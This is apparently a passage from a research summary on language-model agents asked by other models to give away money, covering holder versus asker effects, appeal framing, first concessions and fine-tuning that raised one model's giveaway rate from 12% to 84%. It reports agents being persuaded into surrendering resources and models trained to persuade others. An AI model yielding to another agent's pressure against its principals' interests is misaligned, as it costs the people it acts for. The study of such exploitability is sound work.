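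Which model held the money explained 47% of the variation in how much it gave, while which model was asking explained only 2%. Some of this gap came from extreme cases, including three models that gave away almost nothing and two that the researchers had trained to persuade. Without those five, the holder's identity still explained about five times as much of the variation as the asker's (22% compared with 4%).

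Changing the appeal also had little effect. When the request was for one named person instead of a group in crisis, the messages changed a good deal, but the holders gave about the same amount. This fits Liu's finding that a false deadline made little difference to the agents. In both cases, the receiving model's tendencies seem to matter more than the particular story it is given.

The size of the first concession predicted the outcome better than its timing did. Holders that first gave something on turn 1 lost 38.5% of the money on average, and those that started later lost 41.6%. Holders went on to give everything in 4% of games when the first gift was 5 dollars or less, and in 80% when it was between 25 and 50 dollars. Models that usually refused the opening request lost the least overall.

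Sadab and colleagues changed this habit in both directions through training. They trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive conversations that contained almost no refusals, and the share it gave away as a holder rose from 12% to 84%. The conversations were not adversarial, and the training method did not target refusal. They also trained a smaller model to copy two holders that had never lost, and its losses fell from 95% to 1%. Training a sales agent to be more persuasive could therefore make it much easier to exploit when a buyer asks it for a discount.

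The comparison with bargaining is limited, because a holder always does best by refusing every request and keeping its 100 dollars, while a seller that refuses every offer keeps the bicycle but loses the surplus. In Bergemann and colleagues' price negotiations, what a seller got depended heavily on the counterparty, and neither side could do well just by refusing. The two situations differ most near a deadline. An agent that has learned to turn down the first offer can recover in round 2 of 10, but if the first serious offer arrives in round 10, the same habit makes it refuse 130 dollars for a bicycle it would have sold for 100.
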